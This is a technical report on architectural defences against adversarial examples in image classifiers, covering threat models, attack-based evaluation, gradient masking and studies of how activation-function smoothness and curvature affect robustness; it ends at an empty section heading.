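# Architectural approaches to adversarial robustness

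## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. People typically don't notice the change. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Architectural approaches change the network itself. Some researchers replace its activation functions (the non-linear functions that each unit applies to its summed inputs) with smoother ones. Others search automatically for structures that resist attack, or put filters modelled on human vision in front of the classifier. They often train the altered network adversarially as well, which makes it hard to tell whether a gain comes from the architecture or the training.

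Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces them to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by editing the e-mails. About ten years later, researchers were surprised by how small a change could fool a deep network. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, includes one normally trained network for comparison. This network correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered test photographs, but 0.00% when an attacker may shift each colour value by about 3% of its range.

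### Threat models and norms

A claim of robustness is meaningful only if it specifies the attacker. Security researchers call this specification a threat model, and it covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) assumes a white-box attacker by default, following the rule in cryptography that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design. The paper allows a defender to draw fresh random numbers at each run, provided that the attacker knows the distribution.

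Capability comes down to a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Treat an image as a long list of numbers x, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the change as a second list δ of the same length. Three norms recur:

- The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest single entry of δ, ignoring sign. It caps how far any one colour value moves but lets the attacker move all of them.
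- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared entries.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, so the attacker can spend the whole allowance on a few pixels or spread it thinly.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so L∞ budgets are given in units of 1/255. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets every value move by up to eight levels. Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. Changing all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L1 length of 96 and an L2 length of 1.74, which exceeds an L2 budget of 0.5.

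Real attackers need not respect these limits. They can rotate an image, or stick something on the object before anyone photographs it. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded attacker is a poor match for real threats, but they defend it as useful to study because it is precisely defined and because a network that fails against it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

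### A worked example with a linear score

The simplest classifier computes a weighted sum, w·x, and chooses one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Adding δ to the image adds w·δ to the score. Under an L∞ budget the attacker's best move is to shift every input by the full ε, in whichever direction hurts, so δᵢ = −ε·sign(wᵢ) for an image with a positive score. Each input then contributes ε·|wᵢ|, and the worst possible change is

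ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 30.72. Each weight is small, but the effects of tiny, coordinated changes to all the inputs add up, so an attacker can move the score by about 0.12 at a budget of 1/255, 0.96 at 8/255 and 1.93 at 16/255. An image whose score is 0.5 on the right side of the boundary is still classified correctly at 1/255, but it can be misclassified once the budget is a little above 4/255.

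An attack differs from random noise because its changes are coordinated. If the signs of the changes were random, a perturbation of 8/255 on every input would typically move this score by about 0.017, about 55 times less than the attack does. Good performance on noisy images is therefore weak evidence of adversarial robustness. The choice of norm also matters. An L2 budget of 0.5 moves the same score by at most 0.28, too little to change the classification, and an L1 attacker would have to raise fifty colour values from zero to full brightness to reach the decision boundary.

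*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) extended this arithmetic to deep networks, hypothesising that they are too linear to resist such perturbations. The paper's fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the network as linear around one image. It computes the gradient of the loss, the number that training tries to keep small, with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. The paper presented the method's success on undefended networks as evidence for the hypothesis. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later reported evidence against it, finding that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, with significantly more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one. The worked example therefore shows how budget and dimension multiply but does not fully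 explain why deep networks fail. If non-linearity is concentrated along attack directions, the choice of activation function could plausibly affect robustness.

### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss ℓ small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

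min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here y is the correct label. The attacker solves the inner maximization with the weights held fixed, and the defender solves the outer minimization. In practice, training alternates between the two, attacking each batch of images and then updating the weights on the perturbed images before moving to the next batch.

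The standard way to approximate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made the basis of adversarial training. Under an L∞ budget, PGD starts from a random point within the budget, changes every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips any pixel that is more than ε from its original value or outside the range from 0 to 1. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats. If the score is linear, a single step of size ε from the original image finds the exact maximum, but a deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so many small steps usually work better than one large one. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so training against a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary training.

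This procedure is not guaranteed to solve the outer problem. Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient taken at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for improving the weights, but the theorem assumes a continuously differentiable function. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. The 2017 paper acknowledged that ReLU breaks the assumption and that PGD finds only approximate maxima, but reported that the adversarial loss still fell steadily in training. Smooth activation functions would satisfy the assumption, but PGD would still find only approximate maxima.

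### Two loss landscapes

Claims that an architecture "smooths the loss landscape" can refer to either of two surfaces. The input loss landscape, which PGD climbs, is how the loss varies with the image when the weights are fixed. The weight loss landscape, which training descends, is how the loss varies with the weights when the data are fixed. A toy network with one input x and two weights a and b in sequence shows how much these surfaces can differ. Its output, a·b·x, is a straight line in x when the weights are fixed but a saddle in a and b when x is fixed.

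Smoothness in the input can mean that the loss changes slowly or that its gradient does. If the loss rises slowly in every direction around an image, a bounded attacker cannot raise it much, which is close to what robustness means. If only the gradient changes slowly, an attack can follow it more reliably. This helps the attacker at test time and helps the defender only by producing stronger examples during training. A smoother weight landscape may make a good set of weights easier to find, but it does not directly affect how much an attacker can raise the loss.

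*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) compared networks of the same architecture and found that the normally trained ones were significantly less smooth than the robustly trained ones. If a network has both a new activation function and adversarial training, a smooth input landscape is therefore not by itself evidence that the activation function caused the smoothness.

### What an attack can and cannot show

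Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, but computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead attack the network and measure the share of images that it still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, since a better attack may cause more errors. Certified methods prove lower bounds, which Croce and colleagues describe as often far below the true value. Nearly every robust accuracy in the literature on architecture is an upper bound, and how close it is to the true value depends on the attack used.

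AutoAttack is the standard attempt to measure robustness without depending on the attacker's skill. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a loss built from ratios of the network's raw class scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 published deterministic models. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. *Reducing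 information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimal test, however, and at least one defence has passed it and then failed against an attack written for that defence.

A network that adds random noise to its input or layers gives a different gradient each time. Expectation over transformation (EoT) handles this by averaging gradients over many random transformations. The gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker samples the transformation repeatedly at each step and follows the mean. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step when they tested randomised defences, and robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure in seven of nine evaluations. In one, an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy dropped from 52.8% to 26.3%. Carlini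 and colleagues suggest checking the attack by fixing the randomness at a single value and attacking again. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to the noise.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Gradient masking occurs when a defence's gradients don't point to the adversarial examples that exist, so attacks that follow the gradients miss them and the network looks robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They describe three causes, all of which a network designer can introduce by accident: a component that is non-differentiable or numerically unstable, a component that is random, and a computation so deep that gradients vanish or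 explode. When a filter roughly preserves the image but has no usable derivative, their attack runs it as normal on the forward pass and replaces it with the identity function on the backward pass.

Gradient masking can occur in a network without unusual components. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Their PGD variant with cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while the variant with the ratio loss reduced it to 41.16%. The raw class scores were so large that the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero at nearly every pixel. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions, restored the gradient, so the loss can look flat around an input just because of the scale of the scores.

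Athalye and colleagues give the best-known checks on a robustness evaluation. A larger budget should lower accuracy, and an unlimited one should reduce it to zero. Iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks, and attacks that use gradients should beat those that do not. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Failing any of these checks suggests that the gradients are misleading. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so accuracy above chance at that budget means the attack failed.

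If accuracy does not fall at all as PGD goes from one step to many, the gradient is not helping the attack and masking is likely. But accuracy should eventually level off, and Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to confirm that it has. If accuracy is the same at 100 steps and 200, this suggests that the attack has converged, though it may have converged on a poor answer.

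A defence that passes all these checks may still be masking its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers have come to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some cases of masking, particularly in defences that inject noise, do not show them. Stronger evidence comes from an adaptive attack, which is designed to break a particular defence by someone who has studied how it works.

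### Datasets, customary budgets and RobustBench

Most experiments use three datasets of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, and ImageNet has much larger images in 1,000 classes. Croce and colleagues set the budgets for the RobustBench leaderboard at values already established in the literature, which are small enough that the true label should not change. These budgets are 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for both CIFAR datasets, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. The table gives the number of defended models and their average accuracies on each of the leaderboard's main tracks, as reported in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

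| Dataset | Budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

These are averages over years of work, and the best CIFAR-10 model counted at 8/255 reaches 75.28%. Robustness also tends to reduce clean accuracy. Bunzel compared each model with a normally trained network of the same or a closely related architecture, and found an average loss of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 17.47 on CIFAR-100. These figures are approximate because about half of the comparisons use a related architecture rather than an identical one.

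RobustBench excludes networks whose gradients are zero by construction, networks with any randomness in the forward pass, and networks that run an optimisation loop at test time, because standard attacks cannot reliably measure their robustness. This leaves some architectural defences unranked, such as a filter that quantises the image or a layer that adds noise at test time, and readers have to rely on whatever attacks the designers or critics chose to run. The leaderboard also flags an eligible network's result as doubtful when the gradient-free Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. An architectural defence, the k-winners-take-all activation of Xiao and colleagues, prompted this flag. Its designers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack thirty times lowered it to 7.40%.

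### What counts as an architectural change

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, sort the ways of improving adversarial training into data, network design and training configuration. This report covers network design, though not everything they place in that category. An architectural change alters the computation that turns an image into class scores. It can change the activation functions, normalisation layers, pattern of connections, depth or width, or it can add a front-end. A front-end is a block placed before the trained network, often with fixed weights, that transforms the image first. Extra or synthetic training images, a different loss function, a longer schedule and a stronger training attack do not change that computation. Neither does adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the weights during training.

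Noise counts as architecture if it stays in the network at test time, and as data augmentation if it is used only in training. The survey also classes the softmax temperature, a constant that rescales the class scores, as network design. Changing it at test time alters no decision and can mask gradients, so it is a poor candidate for an architectural defence. Width and depth are part of the architecture, but a wider or deeper network also has more weights and takes more computation to train, so a comparison that lets them vary cannot separate the effect of a design from the effect of its size.

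## The case for smooth activation functions

Most image classifiers use ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Adversarial training uses gradients both to build the attack and to update the weights, so abrupt changes in the gradient could impair both steps. The case for smooth activation functions began with this concern. Later work focuses more on how quickly the slope changes than on whether it jumps.

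### What a jump in slope could do

If the loss is 5·ReLU(x − 0.01) − x and an attacker may move x by up to 0.1 either way from 0, the initial gradient is −1 because the ReLU is off. A one-step attack therefore moves x down to −0.1, which raises the loss to 0.1. Moving x up to 0.1 would have raised the loss to 0.35, because the ReLU switches on at 0.01. The gradient is correct at x = 0, but it doesn't reflect the ReLU's effect above 0.01. If the attacker instead computes the gradient with a function whose slope rises gradually through zero, such as the scaled softplus defined below with α = 10, the gradient becomes about +1.4 and the attack moves x up.

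The same thing can happen when training updates the weights. A unit whose input is just below zero for some image gets no gradient from that image, and a tiny change in the weights can switch the full gradient on. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reported that training works with ReLU anyway, so the question is how much these jumps cost. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) expresses the problem as a bound on how far the gradient can differ between two sets of weights:

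‖∇f(θ₁) − ∇f(θ₂)‖ ≤ L·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + C.

C is zero for a smooth network, so nearby weights have similar gradients, but it is positive for a ReLU network, where the gradient may jump no matter how small the weight update. The paper concludes that non-smooth activations give adversarial training a craggier weight loss landscape. The result is an upper bound on the change in gradient, so it allows large jumps without showing how often they occur.

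*RCR-AF* (2025), which proposes a tunable activation function, adds that ReLU units can go "dead" because they suppress every negative input. It also wrongly attributes discontinuous decision boundaries to ReLU, which is continuous; only its slope is discontinuous.

### Softplus, SiLU and GELU

The usual replacements look like ReLU with the corner rounded off. In the table, s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal. SiLU is also called Swish.

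| Function | Formula | Slope | Maximum curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | ln(1 + eˣ) | s(x) | 0.25 |
| Scaled softplus | ln(1 + e^(αx)) / α | s(αx) | α/4 |
| SiLU | x·s(x) | s(x) + x·s(x)·(1 − s(x)) | 0.5 |
| Scaled SiLU | x·s(αx) | s(αx) + αx·s(αx)·(1 − s(αx)) | α/2 |
| GELU | x·Φ(x) | Φ(x) + x·φ(x) | 0.80 |

Activation curvature is the size of the second derivative, and for all five functions it peaks at x = 0. Softplus has second derivative s(x)·(1 − s(x)), where s is the sigmoid function. This is largest at x = 0, where s(x) = ½. GELU has second derivative φ(x)·(2 − x²), where φ is the standard normal density. At zero this equals 2φ(0), or about 0.80.

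As α grows, scaled softplus and scaled SiLU approach ReLU and their maximum curvature grows without limit, but they remain smooth at every finite α. Smooth activation functions therefore range from ones that are almost straight near zero to ones that are hard to tell from ReLU.

### Smooth Adversarial Training

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) made the first large-scale case for replacing ReLU. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs. The training attack was a single PGD step of size 4/255 within a budget of 4/255, which made training only about 1.5 times slower than usual. They measured robust accuracy with 200 steps of PGD at the same budget.

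Their most informative experiment kept the network's function unchanged by using ReLU in every forward pass, but used the slope of scaled softplus (α = 10) in some backward passes. The two stages of adversarial training compute gradients separately, so they could change the backward pass in one stage at a time.

| Where softplus's slope replaced ReLU's | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
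| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| In the attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| In the weight updates only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| In both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Better gradients in the attack raised robust accuracy and slightly lowered clean accuracy, as a stronger training attack usually does. To check that the attack had become stronger, Xie and colleagues ran one-step PGD with softplus's slope against two trained ReLU networks. The attack lowered the accuracy of the normally trained network from 16.9% to 12.9%, but lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained network only from 48.7% to 48.0%.

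The larger gain came from the weight updates, which also lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59. Extra computation did not produce the same gain. A second attack step during training added only 0.6 points of robust accuracy. Doubling the epochs lowered the training loss to 2.62 and raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points, but reduced robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

Xie and colleagues then used smooth functions in the forward pass too. Scaled softplus reached 38.7% robust accuracy, and SiLU reached 42.3% with a clean accuracy of 69.7%. SiLU's gain over ReLU was 9.3 points, compared with 3.9 from better gradients alone. Using SiLU's own slope in only the backward pass might have gained more than 3.9 points, but much of SiLU's improvement could come from the function's shape rather than from cleaner gradients.

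Two further experiments tried to isolate the effect of smoothness. Because SiLU and softplus, unlike ReLU, respond to negative inputs, Xie and colleagues built SmoothReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and x − ln(αx + 1)/α for positive ones, with α learned in training. It reached 40.3%, so an activation function can produce a gain without responding to negative inputs.

The other experiment used ELU, which equals x for positive inputs and α(eˣ − 1) for negative ones. Its slope is continuous only at α = 1. When α was raised to 2, ELU lost 7.9 points of robust accuracy, while CELU, a version that stays smooth at every α, lost only 0.5. This comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothness, because ELU at α = 2 is also steeper. Its slope rises to 2 just below zero, while CELU's never exceeds 1, and a steeper function amplifies perturbations.

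The attack checks were reasonable for the time, though the ImageNet figures come from PGD alone, not AutoAttack. PGD lowered the SiLU network's accuracy to 48.7% with 5 steps, 43.7% with 10, 42.7% with 50 and 42.3% with 200, so accuracy had nearly levelled off. PGD may also work less well against ReLU than against SiLU, because at test time it relies on the same gradients as in training. The ReLU baseline would then look more robust than it is, and the measured gain from SiLU would be too small.

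SiLU also helped larger networks. A ReLU network three times as deep as ResNet-50 reached 39.4% robust accuracy, below the 42.3% of ResNet-50 with SiLU. When Xie and colleagues increased depth, width and image resolution together, ReLU reached 46.3% and SiLU 51.2%. Their best network was EfficientNet-L1, a very large model from a family whose proportions were set partly by automatic search. With SiLU, heavier regularisation and a longer training schedule, it reached 82.2% clean and 58.6% robust accuracy, against 72.7% and 47.0% for the previous best. This was a record in 2020 but no longer is. The previous best was a ResNet-152 with softplus, so the comparison mixes a change of architecture with a change of activation function.

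Results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with one-step PGD at 8/255 and tested it with AutoAttack. Softplus gained 2.3 points over ReLU and GELU gained 0.7, but ELU did significantly worse than ReLU, as did SiLU, the best function on ImageNet. Their training errors were also higher than ReLU's, by 4.1 points for SiLU and 10.6 for ELU, which suggests that the networks were underfitting the data. Xie and colleagues attributed this to CIFAR-10's sensitivity to training settings and left further study to later work.

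### Low curvature as a rival explanation

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then falls, even as the network keeps improving on the training images. This is called robust overfitting, and it is consistent with what happened when Xie and colleagues doubled the training time. The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the saved weights that did best on held-out images.

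In 2021, Singla, Singla and colleagues, in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, argued that low curvature limits this overfitting and that smoothness is not required. Their theoretical argument concerns the input loss landscape. For a two-layer network f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input is

W₁ᵀ · diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) · W₁,

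where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A larger σ″ therefore tends to make the output bend more as the image changes. Suppose an image lies a distance c from the decision threshold in score, the gradient has length g, and the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is ν. If a second-order approximation holds, the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label is at least

(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With c = g = 1, this bound is close to 1 when ν is near zero, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.33 when ν is 12. If nothing else changes, more curvature lets the attacker reach the boundary with a smaller perturbation. In practice the gradient and the weights change too, and Singla and colleagues offer the analysis as intuition rather than proof. They did find larger eigenvalues in adversarially trained ResNet-18s with high-curvature activations.

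The main experiments used a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD at 8/255 and tested with 20-step PGD and five restarts. On CIFAR-10, the final ReLU network had robust accuracy of 82.46% on training images and 49.25% on test images. For SiLU, the figures were 56.15% and 48.91%. SiLU cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 33 points to 7 because it fit the training images less closely, and test accuracy did not improve. With early stopping, ReLU had higher robust test accuracy, at 51.06% against 49.41% for SiLU.

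Low curvature helped more on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10. After the full 200 epochs, robust accuracy was 24.29% with SiLU and 18.81% with ReLU. With early stopping, the two were nearly equal, at 25.82% for SiLU and 25.91% for ReLU. Low curvature seems to have had much the same effect as early stopping, though it allowed training to run to the end and left SiLU with about one percentage point more clean accuracy.

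Evidence against smoothness comes from Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a constant k instead of setting them to zero. Its slope still jumps at zero, so Singla and colleagues used the size of the jump, |1 − k|, as its approximate curvature. The gap between training and test accuracy was 33 points at k = 0, which is ordinary ReLU, but 4 points at k = 0.5, so a function can limit overfitting without being smooth. The smooth function x·tanh(x), whose maximum curvature is 2, finished with 47.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, worse than ReLU. This is weaker evidence, because x·tanh(x) gives the same output for x and −x and hardly resembles ReLU.

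A SiLU network with a width factor of 4 matched a ReLU network with a width factor of 15. The benefit shrank in wider networks, and at large widths the two activation functions performed about equally.

### Activation functions that learn their shape

If the best curvature is unknown, training could choose it. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, made α a trainable parameter shared by the whole network. They also introduced PSSiLU, which adds a second parameter β to control the output for negative inputs:

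x · (s(αx) − β) / (1 − β).

Dai and colleagues first varied the shapes by hand in normally trained networks, to separate the effect of shape from that of adversarial training. Such networks have almost no resistance to strong attacks, so they used two weak ones, four-step PGD and Square Attack with 1,000 queries. For scaled SiLU and scaled softplus, robustness rose with curvature and then fell, and the best values of α were above 1. When α was learned during adversarial training, both functions moved towards the shape of ReLU. These learned shapes fit the training data well, but they do not necessarily generalise.

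The gains depended heavily on extra data. Without extra images, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 44.58% under AutoAttack with ReLU and 44.70% with PSSiLU. With six million synthetic images from a generative model, it scored 53.67% and 58.21%. The larger WideResNet-28-10, also trained with synthetic data, scored 59.27% with ReLU and 61.96% with PSSiLU. With synthetic data, switching ResNet-18 from ReLU to PSSiLU gained 4.54 points and added only two parameters, while keeping ReLU and moving to WideResNet-28-10 gained 5.60 points and added 25.3 million.

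The function's final shape probably doesn't explain all of this. PSSiLU's β ended up at zero, which turns the function into scaled SiLU, yet PSSiLU beat scaled SiLU by 3.01 points on ResNet-18 with synthetic data. Dai and colleagues suggest that the extra parameter helps training find a better minimum. Variation between runs could also contribute, since they used a single random seed for these experiments. They also chose each network's checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on the test set, which may inflate every figure slightly.

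### The 2026 study of maximum curvature

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, swept curvature over a much wider range. They used a family of functions from *RCR-AF*, an earlier paper of theirs. It starts with scaled softplus and produces each new member by differentiating the last one and multiplying by x. Here β counts how many times the operation has been applied, and has nothing to do with the β in PSSiLU:

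- β = 0 is scaled softplus, ln(1 + e^(αx))/α, with maximum curvature α/4.
- β = 1 is scaled SiLU, x·s(αx), with maximum curvature α/2.
- β = 2 is x·[s(αx) + αx·s(αx)·(1 − s(αx))], with maximum curvature α.

Each step doubles the curvature at zero, so Yu and colleagues could give functions of different shapes the same maximum curvature. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with DAJAT, a form of adversarial training built around data augmentation, and varied α from 1 to 50. The three members' robust accuracies differed when plotted against α but nearly overlapped when plotted against maximum curvature, for values below 15. All three peaked when maximum curvature was between 4 and 10.

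Scaled SiLU showed the same peak on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 with two other training methods, DKL and TRADES. With TRADES, the peak also appeared in WideResNet-28-10. The evidence for a decline above a maximum curvature of 10 is weaker for scaled softplus, because that function reaches only 12.5 at an α of 50.

At a curvature of 7, the three functions reached between 54.49% and 54.79% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Under the same training, ReLU reached 51.37%, GELU 51.69% and SiLU 48.08%. The best of the three, scaled SiLU with α = 14, also had the highest clean accuracy, at 87.24% compared with 85.23% for ReLU. In a separate timing test of ordinary training, scaled SiLU took 6.93 minutes and used 1.25 GB of memory, while ReLU took 5.88 minutes and used 0.73 GB.

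Their explanation concerns the weight loss landscape. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and each diagonal entry measures how sharply the loss bends when one weight changes alone. Take a network with one hidden layer, output f, target y and squared loss ½(f − y)². Let w be the weight from input xⱼ to a hidden unit, z the unit's input and v its outgoing weight. Differentiating the loss once with respect to w gives (f − y)·v·σ′(z)·xⱼ. Differentiating again gives the diagonal entry:

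(v·σ′(z)·xⱼ)² + (f − y)·v·σ″(z)·xⱼ².

The first term is never negative and does not involve the activation's curvature. The second term is proportional to σ″(z) and to the prediction error f − y. In a deeper network, the second term becomes a sum over all paths from that unit to later units, each contributing its own σ″. Adversarial training keeps prediction errors large, so Yu and colleagues argue that the activation's curvature should matter more in adversarial training.

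Diagonal entries can be positive or negative, so their sum could hide sharp bends that cancel out. Yu and colleagues instead used the root mean square of the entries. They measured the lowest values when maximum curvature was between 4 and 10, the same range that gave the best robustness. They interpret this as a trade-off in which too little curvature makes the network nearly linear and too much makes the loss landscape sharp.

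The derivation explains only one side of that trade-off. The slope of scaled softplus always rises by exactly 1, so a taller peak in σ″ must be narrower, and a higher maximum does not mean more curvature overall. Squaring gives tall, narrow peaks more weight, however, so this measure plausibly grows with α. The formula does not directly explain why the measure rises again when maximum curvature drops below about 4. Perhaps nearly linear networks fit badly, which leaves larger errors to multiply the second term. Clean accuracy also fell in that range, which is consistent with this explanation.

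The derivation of this mechanism assumes a fully connected network with squared loss, but the experiments used convolutional classifiers. Yu and colleagues also measured the Hessian only on normally trained networks, so they have not shown that it behaves the same way under adversarial training.

Yu and colleagues' robustness results come from one training run per setting and use AutoAttack at 8/255 only, so other perturbation budgets remain untested. Neighbouring values of α serve as rough repeats, which makes a broad peak more believable than any single point on it. The comparison with other functions is less reliable because it compares a family tuned over many values of α with single runs of standard functions. Curvature also cannot fully explain the results. ELU, with a maximum curvature of 1, reached only 43.11%, well below GELU and SiLU, whose maximum curvatures are 0.80 and 0.5.

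Their value for the maximum curvature of Mish, x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)), looks wrong. They give 0.362, which is below SiLU's, but Mish's second derivative at zero is 2 × (1 − 0.6²) × 0.5 = 0.64. This agrees with Singla and colleagues, who rank Mish between GELU and SiLU. The correction helps the argument of Yu and colleagues, because robust accuracy now rises with curvature from SiLU (48.08%) through Mish (48.75%) to GELU (51.69%).

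### Reconciling 0.5 with a range of 4 to 10

Yu and colleagues recommend a maximum curvature between 4 and 10, but that of ordinary SiLU is only 0.5. Scaled SiLU needs an α between 8 and 20 to fall within this range, and scaled softplus needs one between 16 and 40. Singla and colleagues, however, favour SiLU because its curvature is low.

Much of the conflict disappears in their own data. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with scaled SiLU at five values of α and measured robust accuracy at the end of training.

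| α | Maximum curvature | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.24 |
| 2 | 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% | 20.05 |
| 4 | 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% | 33.08 |
| 10 | 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% | 38.57 |

The network with a maximum curvature of 5, the only one inside the range of 4 to 10, had the widest gap between training and test accuracy and the highest test accuracy. With early stopping, it beat ReLU by 0.33 points of robust accuracy and 1.24 points of clean accuracy. Singla and colleagues were trying to reduce the gap, while Yu and colleagues were trying to raise test accuracy. A defender cares about accuracy on new images, so on CIFAR-10 these results favour the higher curvature, though by less than two points over ordinary SiLU.

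Low curvature may still help when overfitting is the main problem. The results of Dai and colleagues are consistent with this. Without extra data, ResNet-18 scored 46.78% with ordinary SiLU and 45.45% with a learned α. With six million synthetic images, the order reversed, and the scores were 54.07% and 55.20%. On the larger network, SiLU scored 47.51% and the learned α 47.03% without extra data, compared with 55.10% and 60.37% with it. Extra data reduces overfitting, and a low-curvature function then mainly restricts what the network can fit. The data augmentation in DAJAT could have the same effect in the 2026 study. But augmentation can't fully explain the peak, because Yu and colleagues also found it with TRADES, which changes the loss rather than the data.

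The ImageNet results are harder to explain this way. Scaled softplus with a curvature of 2.5 reached 38.7%, while SiLU with a curvature of 0.5 reached 42.3%. Overfitting seems an unlikely reason because the training loss remained high. The one-step training attack may be part of the reason. A gradual bend keeps the gradient accurate over a longer step, so low curvature could matter more with one large step than with ten small ones. Softplus and SiLU also have different shapes, so they differ in more than curvature. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, further complicates the comparison because there is evidence that smooth activations help only at certain weight decay settings.

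Both theories can also be right, because Singla and colleagues analyse curvature in the input and Yu and colleagues analyse curvature in the weights. Raising curvature from 0.5 to 5 could make the network more sensitive to its input and still lead training to better weights. A maximum curvature of 4 to 10 is therefore a reasonable starting point for CIFAR-sized images at 8/255, but there is little reason yet to expect the same range to be best on ImageNet.

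### Rescaling activations instead of reshaping them

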